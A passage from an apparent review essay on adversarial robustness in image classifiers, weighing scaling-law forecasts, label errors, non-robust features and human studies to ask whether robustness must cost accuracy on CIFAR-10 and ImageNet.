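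A third approach starts from a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of such a network's parameters received 68% of the total adjustment signal during adversarial training. They propose adjusting only these parameters, and report that on one design this gave higher robust accuracy than adjusting all of them. Both kinds of accuracy depend on the selected parameters. Setting them to zero in a trained network cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, and standard accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

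### A formula for the effect of scale

If scale is what matters, one can ask how far it could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They used seven sets of synthetic images of different quality, and fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{s}}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{u}}{D^{t}}+E\,(1+q)^{v}$$

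N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The FID, q, measures the statistical distance between the synthetic images and real ones, and is 0 for a perfect generator. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality, so a larger network or more data doesn't reduce it.

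The formula gives the best way to split a given amount of computation between network size and data. With perfect images, network size should grow as the 0.48th power of the computation and the amount of data as the 0.52nd power. So with 100 times as much computation, the best choice would be a network about 9 times as large, trained on about 11 times as many images.

The formula predicts slow gains. Its last term, the floor on the loss, is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for one of the best existing generators, whose q is 1.76. With 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, several thousand times what the leading network needed, the predicted loss for that generator is 0.61, close to its floor. Converting losses to accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data and unlimited network size. They estimate about the same accuracy for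 people. Reaching it would take a network about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips that were current in 2024.

The plateau is less certain than the slow progress, because it lies far beyond the range of the experiments and depends on the formula chosen. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law with no floor to the runs with the 1.76 generator. At 10²⁵ operations it predicts a loss of 0.50, below the first formula's floor of 0.56 for the same images. A third formula has a floor of 0.55. Two of the three fits have a plateau because their equations include one, but the prediction that further gains will take very large amounts of compute doesn't depend on the plateau's exact height.

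The estimates also apply to one family of networks with one training method, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and designs to improve on them. A ceiling on robust accuracy also doesn't imply a loss of standard accuracy. Failing the robust test on invalid adversarial images lowers a classifier's standard accuracy only if cameras also produce those images with the original labels.

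### How much of image space a network assigns to one class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason for the slow progress. For each class, they study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, including inputs that look like nothing. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is more than 90% confident that the picture is a cat. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio

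$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples all lie on a line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction open to a CIFAR-10 image.

The ratio is about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the samples for every class looked like noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a few samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140.

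Salvatore and colleagues argue that the high dimension causes the fragility, since a set that fills most of image space lies close to every image. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid. As its dimension grows from very low to 3,072, the average squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But an attack that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only about 3, so the model alone doesn't explain why attacks this small succeed.

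The correlation across networks may also be partly an artifact of the method. If a network is fragile, a tiny change to the starting noise is enough to reach 90% confidence. The samples are then still mostly noise, which spreads over nearly every direction, so the high ratio results from the fragility and doesn't explain it. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they label correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident.

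Whichever way the causation runs, the result doesn't imply a loss of standard accuracy, because a network could stop classifying noise as a cat and still give the same answer on every photograph. The measurements do show that robust training has only partly stopped networks from classifying noise as objects, which people don't do.

### How much of the remaining loss the task could force

The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 scored 99.37% in 2019, about 16 points higher than the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues from 2020. The leading robust network now trails the best ordinary one by 5.8 points. It beats the 2020 network on both accuracy and robustness, so at least ten of those 16 points came from limits on the learner, such as too little data or a poor training method, and not from the task itself.

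The remaining 5.8 points could come from the learner or from the task. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem caps robust accuracy at p/(1−p) times the error rate on unperturbed images, where p is the accuracy of the one robust feature. The leading network's robust accuracy is 11.7 times that error rate, which is within the cap if p is at least 0.921. The theorem is about two classes, so it is only a rough guide to CIFAR-10, but the network's result is consistent with a task in which robust patterns give the right answer on 93% of photographs and the rest can only be classified using fragile patterns.

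Better networks would leave less room for such a conflict. If a network reached 98% standard and 90% robust accuracy, p would have to be at least 0.978. The result would also show directly that the task forces a loss of no more than 2 points at that level of robustness. Better networks could bring this limit closer to zero, but only a network that made no mistakes would bring it to zero. A gap that stopped shrinking would be harder to interpret, because the task might force the loss, or researchers might not have found a better method or had enough computation.

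These limits apply only to the level of robustness a network has reached. The leading network fails on more than a quarter of attacked images, so its scores don't show how much standard accuracy a classifier would have to give up to resist nearly all attacks. Humans are supposed to be the example of such a classifier, but no network trained on CIFAR-10 comes close to that robustness at 8/255.

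## Where networks classify images more accurately than people

A careful person labels about 94% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. The leading robust network does about as well, at 93.68%, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.50%. The argument from human vision works only if people are about as accurate as any classifier can be, so it matters why they fall short. They may lack practice, make careless mistakes, or be marked wrong when the dataset's label is wrong. Or networks may be more accurate because they use non-robust features, which people ignore.

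### People on CIFAR-10

In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy reports that he classified 400 CIFAR-10 images by hand, one at a time, and got about 94% right. With so few images, his true accuracy could be anywhere from about 92% to 96%. He recognised some animals by a distinctive part, such as a cat's ears, but for others he had only the context and overall cues such as colour.

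Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, ran a much larger test. Sixty students each labelled 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so six people saw every image. They could practise on as many training images as they liked and had no time limit. Their average accuracy was 93.91%, and the best student in each group of six averaged 95.78%. The best of the five networks that Ho-Phuoc tested on the same images scored 96.96%. He also counted how many of the six students got each image wrong:

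| Students who were wrong, out of six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 7,929 | 1,247 | 398 | 212 | 121 | 64 | 29 |

At least four of the six students gave the official label on 9,574 images, so a vote among them would score at least 95.7%. If the images where exactly three gave that label were also decided correctly, the vote would score about 97.9%. Many individual mistakes are therefore ones that other people don't make.

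At least four of the six students were wrong on each of the last 214 images in the table. The best ordinary network now misses 50 of the 10,000 test images, so it must give the official label on at least 164 of those 214. Something in those images, or in the labeling process, predicts the label, and most of the students missed it.

On the 7,929 images that all six students got right, the best network of 2018 scored 98.64%, and Ho-Phuoc concluded that networks were less reliable than people on easy images. But he counted images as easy only if every student got them right, so the students' score on them had to be 100%. The same choice lowers the students' score on the other 2,071 images, where they were right about 71% of the time and the network about 90%. The gap on easy images has also shrunk, since the best network today can have missed at most 50 of them, or 0.6%.

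Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected far more answers for the same test images. They paid 2,571 online workers $1.50 each to label 200 images. They dropped the 14 workers who scored below 75% on obvious images shown every 20 trials, which left 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image. These are the CIFAR-10H labels that Zhang and Sun cited. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, drew one of these answers at random for each image and found that 4.62% were wrong, an accuracy of 95.38%.

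By 2019, the best ordinary network had reached 99.37% accuracy on these pictures, making about a seventh as many errors as people. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) therefore overstates human accuracy relative to networks when it describes people and the best classifiers as "approximately equally accurate".

Other workers did much worse. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 labels from 747 online workers, who earned three cents for every ten training images. They had two minutes to label each set of ten but took 47 seconds on average. Individual answers were wrong 17% to 18% of the time, and pooling three answers per image still left an error rate of 9%. The pay gave workers a reason to rush, and the researchers suspected that some had submitted bad answers on purpose. Human accuracy on CIFAR-10 can therefore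 range from about 82% to 96%, depending on who the people are and how they work.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) trained networks on 40,000 of these careless labels. Every network was more accurate on the other 10,000 images than the workers who had supplied the labels, probably because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If workers mislabel one horse in six, more or less at random, a network that sees thousands of horses still learns that "horse" is the usual label for such pictures. So a network can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training images without using any pattern that people can't see.

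### People on ImageNet and traffic signs

ImageNet is harder for people, because they have to choose among 1,000 labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of two people. Ho-Phuoc recounts that each could name five labels per image and was marked right if the correct label was among them. One person labelled 1,500 images and missed 5.1%, and the other labelled 258 and missed 12%. The organisers, quoted in Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, said the annotators learned to recognise a large portion of the classes and labelled a few hundred images in training.

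The better annotator's 5.1% error became the standard figure for human performance. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues reported that a network had surpassed it with an error of 4.94%. That 0.16-point lead was smaller than the uncertainty in the human figure, which was about 1.1 points in either direction because the sample had only 1,500 images. A network that Xie and colleagues described in 2020 had an error of 1.3% on the same five-guess test, a lead too large to be explained by sampling.

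*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made a fairer comparison. Over the course of a year, trained people gave 40,000 images every label that fitted, so that either "desk" or "keyboard" would be correct for a picture of a desk with a keyboard on it. Five trained people then took the full 1,000-label test. Only the newest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 object classes, people were still more accurate than the best network, by 4 percentage points on ImageNet and 11 on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images collected in a similar way.

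The other 410 classes are mostly living things, including the dog breeds, which few people have practised telling apart. We would expect this pattern if people fall behind because they lack expertise. Non-robust features should help networks classify objects too, but in 2020 they didn't help enough for networks to match people. Networks have improved since then, and people may no longer be more accurate on objects.

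Traffic signs take less expertise to classify. *Man vs. computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) compared people and programs on photographs of German signs in 43 classes. People averaged 98.84%, the best person scored 99.22%, and a committee of neural networks scored 99.46%. The photographs are frames of video taken from a car, and all frames of one sign have the same label, so a sign too blurred to read in one frame can have a label that is clear from the next frame.

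| Images | People | Human score | Network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One person, 400 images | About 94% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60 students, 1,000 images each | 93.91% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | One random online answer per image | 95.38% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | Better of two annotators, 1,500 images | 94.9% | 98.7% (2020) |
| Traffic signs | Average person | 98.84% | 99.46% (2012) |

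### Where the labels came from

All these scores measure agreement with an official label. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, CIFAR-10's collectors typed each class name into search engines and scaled the results down, and students assigned to that class rejected images that didn't belong to it. ImageNet's collectors did much the same. For the Border Terrier class, Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned competing against a convnet*, the organisers searched for the name and asked people only whether each image showed one. The people who checked the labels therefore answered an easier question than the people who later took the test, who had to pick the class themselves.

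This procedure raises human scores because the students threw out horse pictures that didn't look like horses to them, which partly builds agreement with human judgment into the test. It also lowers human scores, because a brown blur that turned up under "horse" could stay if the student thought it might be one, even if nobody would have called it a horse unprompted. The blur's label comes from the web page where the picture appeared. Within CIFAR-10, the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe is most likely to occur with images like this.

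*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) found wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. People who reviewed suspicious CIFAR-10 test images confirmed errors in about 0.5% of the set, and at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels appear to be wrong. Someone who classified every CIFAR-10 image correctly would therefore score about 99.5%, close to the best network's 99.50%. Wrong labels can explain only a small part of the human shortfall of four to six points on CIFAR-10, but they could explain much more on ImageNet.

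Networks can also learn the labellers' mistakes. On the wrongly labelled images, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones. With corrected labels, the network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. On CIFAR-10, a 5% rise was enough to put VGG-11 ahead of the larger VGG-19.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Are we done with ImageNet?* They relabelled ImageNet's validation images with a more careful procedure and found that networks' recent gains were substantially smaller on the new labels. Some of the apparent progress had come from learning quirks of the original labelling. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top networks and judged that nearly half were not mistakes.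 About 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. So the official labels overstate networks' lead over people in some ways and understate networks' accuracy in others.

Replacing the official label with the majority's answer doesn't solve the problem, because the majority then scores 100% by definition and no network can beat it. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses majority votes for CIFAR-10H in this way. All eight of its networks agreed on 83.5% of the images, while all the human annotators agreed on only 35.7%. Human agreement could be this low without much doubt about the images. If 51 people each made independent mistakes on 2% of clear images, all 51 would agree on only about 36% of them. Carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement, though, because it is concentrated in similar pairs such as deer and horse or cat and dog.

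### Photographs that people cannot read

Doctors photograph the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients to predict, among other things, the patient's sex. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, the networks could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Doctors had not thought these photographs contained such information, so an untrained person would probably be right about half the time.

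This is the clearest case of a network finding information in a picture that people miss. The label comes from the patient's record and doesn't depend on how anyone perceives the picture. Because people miss this information, they aren't an example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust on this task, however hard they are to fool.

The result doesn't show whether the pattern is fragile. Poplin and colleagues found that the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula influenced the network most, with some signal spread over the rest of the retina. A difference in the shape of the vessels could survive a small change to every pixel, and doctors might learn to see it. A slight shift spread over thousands of pixels would be more like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. Telling these apart would require training a robust network on the same photographs and measuring how much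 of the 97% it keeps.

### Networks that learn from images that look mislabelled

The best-known evidence that networks use patterns people ignore comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training image, such as a horse, and pick a class at random, such as "ship". Change the image slightly until the network answers "ship".
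3. Store the changed image with the label "ship". To a person it is still a horse, so about nine tenths of the new collection looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on this collection alone, and test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their ordinary labels.

The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, where guessing would get 10%. The changes to the training images had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 2 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly. The labels had no connection with what people could see in those images, so the network must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also works on real photographs.

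In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues always used the next class on the list as the new label instead of a random one, so every horse was labeled "ship". A network that learned from shapes would then call every ordinary horse a ship, but the new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Ordinary photographs therefore contain non-robust features that predict the label, and networks learn them in ordinary training.

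The experiment doesn't show that these features explain the networks' lead over people. A photograph of a horse can have both a horse's outline and a faint pattern typical of horse pictures. If the two appear on the same images, a network can ignore the pattern without losing accuracy. The tradeoff exists only if there are images where only the faint patterns indicate the right answer. The scores of 63.3% and 43.7% don't measure how common those images are, since a network could reach either score by being right only about pictures that are obvious to everyone.

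### Other explanations of the same result

Eric Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that this effect doesn't require small changes to the images. He trained a network briefly, collected the training images it got wrong, and kept its wrong answers as their labels. A second network, trained only on these images and labels, classified about half of the ordinary test images correctly. A network's mistakes aren't random, so they contain a lot of information about how it behaves on other images. The second network may be learning to copy the first, and the same may be happening with the changed images in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. If so, the first network must still have learned something about real photographs, but the size of the effect is a poor measure of what any one image contains.

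In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial perturbations that fool networks, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary images. So not every successful attack exploits a useful feature. His result is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' result, because a network can have real flaws and also use fragile patterns.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) pose a more far-reaching challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. It gives each feature a direction in its internal activity, and the directions overlap slightly because there are too many for all of them to be at right angles. An ordinary image activates only a few features, so the overlaps do little harm and the network can learn a threshold that ignores them.

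An attacker can make the overlaps add up. Suppose the direction for "ship" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Raising each feature by 0.2 raises the "ship" signal by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, though no single change is large. The attacker can repeat this at every layer of the network.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training on the same data reduced this packing, known as superposition. In these networks, then, superposition and robustness each affected the other.

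For real image networks the evidence is less direct, since nobody can set the amount of superposition or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. For each one, they trained a sparse autoencoder, another kind of network, to rebuild its activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders did this more accurately for the more robust networks, as one would expect if those had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that this doesn't show that superposition is the only cause of adversarial examples, though they think it could be the main one.

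On their account, if a robust network has to pack its features less tightly, a network of a given size can hold fewer of them and becomes less accurate. The loss would then come from the network's limited size, and a larger network could avoid it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks trained on more data improved in both accuracy and robustness, which fits this explanation but also fits others.

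It also gives another interpretation of the mislabelled-image experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack towards "ship" activates a mixture of useful features that overlap, so a new network can learn from it. People may use some of those features too, such as the shape of a hull. The fragility would then come from how the network stores such features, and a classifier that stored them differently could use them safely. Ilyas and colleagues instead interpret the pattern itself as fragile, which means every robust classifier has to do without it.

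The two explanations can both be partly right. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that averages weak features is accurate but fragile. It has no hidden units, so its fragility doesn't come from superposition. Experiments on the inside of networks can't fully determine whether photographs contain enough such features to matter.

### Do people use the same patterns as networks?

Ordinary photographs are poor evidence about which patterns people use, because people and networks give the same answer to most of them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) instead computed images on which two networks confidently disagreed, so at least one of the networks had to be a bad model of the person. They computed images for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10's classes, and asked people how likely each class was to be in each image.

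The networks that best predicted people's judgments modeled how images are distributed as well as which label goes with which image, but none fully explained those judgments. This supports the view that ordinary networks rely on patterns that people don't use. But the images were artificial, as in Reznik and colleagues' test of robust networks, so the result doesn't show that these patterns explain networks' higher accuracy on photographs.

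Another way to make networks more like people is to train them on human uncertainty. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of human answers for each image, so a picture that 40 people called a cat and 11 called a dog was labeled partly cat and partly dog. With 9,000 training images, this raised average accuracy on ordinary images from 83.5% to 84.5%. Under a weak one-step attack, accuracy improved for five of eight network designs, in one case from 24% to 35%. Under projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, accuracy was 0% for networks trained on standard labels and 1% for those trained on human answers. Learning from people's answers did not reduce accuracy, but it produced almost no robustness, so the networks evidently reached those answers by a different and more fragile method.

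### Lack of expertise or the price of robustness

People seem to do worse than networks on ImageNet mostly because they lack expertise and because the labels have quirks. Training people closed most of their gap with the networks of 2020, and people did best on the classes they knew from daily life. On traffic signs, the best person trailed the committee of networks by only 0.24 percentage points, so there is very little to explain.

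The reason networks beat people on CIFAR-10 is less clear. Everyone knows what a horse and a deer look like, so people don't lack expertise in the ordinary sense, but they may lack practice with 32-pixel pictures. Ho-Phuoc's students could have studied all 50,000 training images but tended to stop early because most of the pictures they saw were easy, and he thinks more practice on hard ones could have raised their scores. He also suggests that networks get some hard test images right because those images resemble particular training images, which would mean the networks are relying on memory for those images.

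A lack of information in the image doesn't explain all of people's errors. Kerrigan and colleagues combined one human answer per image with the probabilities from a network that was wrong on 6.10% of the images. The person alone was wrong on 4.62% and the combination on 2.85%, so the person and the network each had evidence that the other lacked or used wrongly. Today's best networks are much more accurate than that one, so a person has less to add to them.

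Even so, if people resist every change within the budget, the students' majority vote is a robust classifier that is right on at least 95.7% of CIFAR-10's test images. Robustness can then require a loss of at most 4.3 points of accuracy on these images. This limit is tighter than the 6.3 points set by the leading robust network, and it would hold for a much higher level of robustness. There could still be a real tradeoff of a few points, on the images where the vote is wrong and the best ordinary network is right.

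The two explanations make different predictions about those images. If people could learn to label them correctly by practising with feedback, the shortfall was a lack of expertise, and human vision could still meet the accuracy premise. If practice didn't help, and networks also began to mislabel these images when robust training removed their non-robust features, the shortfall would look much more like a consequence of robustness. Even then, a robust network that labelled them correctly would show that the shortfall was avoidable.

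## How people fare on images built to fool networks

The majority vote of Ho-Phuoc's students implies that robustness lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 4.3 points, but only if people resist every change within the budget. Experimenters have tested this only with changes computed to fool networks. A person who mislabels an altered picture is not robust at that budget, but one who labels it correctly might still be fooled by another change of the same size.

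### Altered photographs seen for a fraction of a second

People label most altered photographs correctly when they can take their time, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) severely limited viewing time in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Each of 38 people saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of random black-and-white patterns to cut short further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

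Elsayed and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and large enough for people to see the change. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a change that fools ten networks is more likely to fool another classifier. They also put a filter in front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, roughly as the eye does. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

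People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals or the flipped controls. For an experiment with the same design, budget and number of participants, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation than with the flipped control.

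People might make extra mistakes simply because the perturbation spoils the picture. To check this, Elsayed and colleagues sometimes showed a photograph that fitted neither label, such as an airplane altered so that networks classified it as a dog, and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. These perturbations could be slightly larger, up to 40/255. In all three groups of images, people chose the target label more than half the time. So people can pick up something of the target class in the perturbation, at least when they have to guess.

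These results are weak evidence against the robustness premise, because both premises have to hold under the same viewing conditions. Ho-Phuoc's students had no time limit, and people who see a picture for 63 milliseconds make mistakes even on unaltered pictures. Elsayed and colleagues write that a person with unlimited time generally still sees the original class. But the attack still has some effect. When 50 online participants chose between cat and dog without a time limit, they were wrong on 13.5% of the altered photographs and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of this effect may come from perturbations covering up the parts of the picture that people need.

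### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for an effect at the budgets that researchers use for networks (2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255), on photographs 256 pixels wide. They showed participants two altered copies of one photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

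Someone who sees no relevant difference between the copies would pick the one the networks favour on 50% of trials. The 389 participants picked it 52% of the time at a budget of 2/255, and between 55% and 57% of the time on average over the four budgets. People would reach 52% if they followed the perturbation on one trial in 25 and guessed on the rest. A network that had played no part in computing the perturbations picked the favoured copy 85.3% of the time at 2/255.

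This small bias hardly affected ordinary labelling. People made relatively few errors when asked what a single altered photograph showed, even at 16/255. A perturbation can tip the choice between two equally poor options, but the much stronger signal from the omelette itself outweighs it. The argument from human vision depends on this behaviour, and people showed it at twice the CIFAR-10 budget, although the photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10's and the perturbations were designed to fool networks.

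### Changes computed against robust networks

How well people classify these images depends heavily on which network the attacker uses. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed photographs 224 pixels wide from nine familiar classes, such as dog, frog and insect. They computed the perturbations against four versions of the same network design, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different perturbation budgets. Online participants saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose among all nine labels.

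The main comparisons allowed perturbations up to an ℓ2 distance of 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. People can still recognise a photograph with random noise of that size, and they could also recognise photographs with perturbations computed against the ordinary network. But when Gaziv and colleagues computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The method worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55%), and varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

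The size of the allowed change explains part of the contrast with Veerabadran and colleagues. An ℓ2 change of 30, spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, moves each value by about 20 steps out of 255. Moving each value by 8 steps takes an ℓ2 change of only about 12. The result refutes the idea that people resist every change no larger than the random noise they tolerate, but it doesn't show how they would do at 8/255.

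Gaziv and colleagues also tested the same pictures on a second robust network, which had the same design and training budget as the first but a different random starting point. The attacker had targeted neither this network nor the people, so the comparison between them is unusually fair. People needed about twice as large a perturbation as the network before their answers changed at the same rate. People were more robust, but by much less than the common view that they are impossible to fool would suggest.

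These participants may have been right, since a picture that began as a frog may now look like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time to look will need something better than human labels to establish the correct answer.

### How well a network stands in for a person

All these experiments use a network as a stand-in for the person, so they can find only weaknesses that the two share. Researchers disagree about how much they share. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably anticipate which label a network would give to an adversarial image, even when the image was a collage of features or looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between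 people and networks was weak and varied a lot across people and images. Agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the labels on offer. They suggest that people often made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Many of these images were not small alterations of photographs, so the dispute is more about whether people and networks use similar patterns than about human robustness.

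An experiment by Reznik and colleagues shows that testing a network on pictures built to expose a different one can hide its weaknesses. They used pictures that made two robust networks disagree, and gave people no time limit to judge them. Each of four robust networks agreed with people only about half the time on the pictures built to expose it. Agreement was no better (45.3% to 54.5%) on pictures where all ten people who judged them gave the same answer. On pictures built to expose other networks, the same four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the pictures, averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

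So a classifier's peculiarities show up mostly when someone attacks that particular classifier. The people in these experiments have had an easier test, because the images they saw were built to fool something else. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, but say they cannot tell because it is so hard to target an individual observer. In principle, an attack that needs only a system's answers, like the Square attack in AutoAttack, could be run on a person, but it would take a great many answers about each picture. Until someone does this, people's resistance to attacks built for other systems is weak evidence for the premise that human vision is robust.

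In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training made a large difference to how well perturbations transferred to people, but further gains in robust accuracy may not make a network a better model of human vision. Among the 17 extra networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

### People and the leading network on the same CIFAR-10 images

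Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on the standard benchmark, CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack had beaten their leading network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of these images, then the clean version, and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

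The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's fell by at least 21%. To get an estimate for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right about the other 7,371 images, which the network had labelled correctly under attack. The average person was right about roughly 1,675 of the 2,629, which gives

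$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}\approx 90.46\%$$

This is close to the plateau that their scaling formula predicts for networks. GPT-4 got 1,160 of the 2,629 right, so the same calculation gives it 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for invalid adversarial images. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four observers (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. They called about 280 of the invalid images (39%) deceptive, because the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. These images clearly show an object of another class, while most of the other invalid images show no clear object.

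| Attacked test images | Number | Correct, average person | Correct, leading network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 7,371 (assumed) | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | about 1,574 | 0 |
| Network wrong, image invalid | 727 | about 101 | 0 |
| All images | 10,000 | 90.46% | 73.71% |
| Valid images only | 9,273 | 96.46% | 79.49% |

People correctly classified only 14% of the invalid images, hardly better than the 10% they would get by guessing. Leaving these images out raises the human score to 96.46%, but much of that rise comes from how they were selected, because an image counted as invalid only if hardly anyone had recognised it.

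The count of 727 could be too low or too high. One confident person was enough to make an image valid, even if the other two saw something else, so the count leaves out some images that would mislead most people. But it also probably includes some images that were unrecognisable before the attack. The 2,629 images are harder than the average test image because they include 632 that the network gets wrong without any perturbation.

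People also struggled with the clean versions, labelling about 85% or 89% of them correctly, depending on whether the 25% drop is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. That means 300 to 400 errors without an attack, and the attack adds another 560 to 660. The perturbation therefore accounts for about six of the 9.5 points by which people fall short of a perfect score.

### What the 90% measures

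The estimate is based on three colleagues who knew the dataset and that many of the images were altered. They also labelled each attacked image before its clean version, so having already seen the picture may have helped them on the clean one. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few people and have put some of the images in a public quiz.

Crediting people with all 7,371 images that nobody labelled is probably too generous. The same credit on the clean images would put the average person's standard accuracy at 96% or 97%, higher than the 93.91% of Ho-Phuoc's students or the 95.38% of the paid online workers. The three researchers may have been more careful than either group, but more likely they would also have missed a few of the 7,371.

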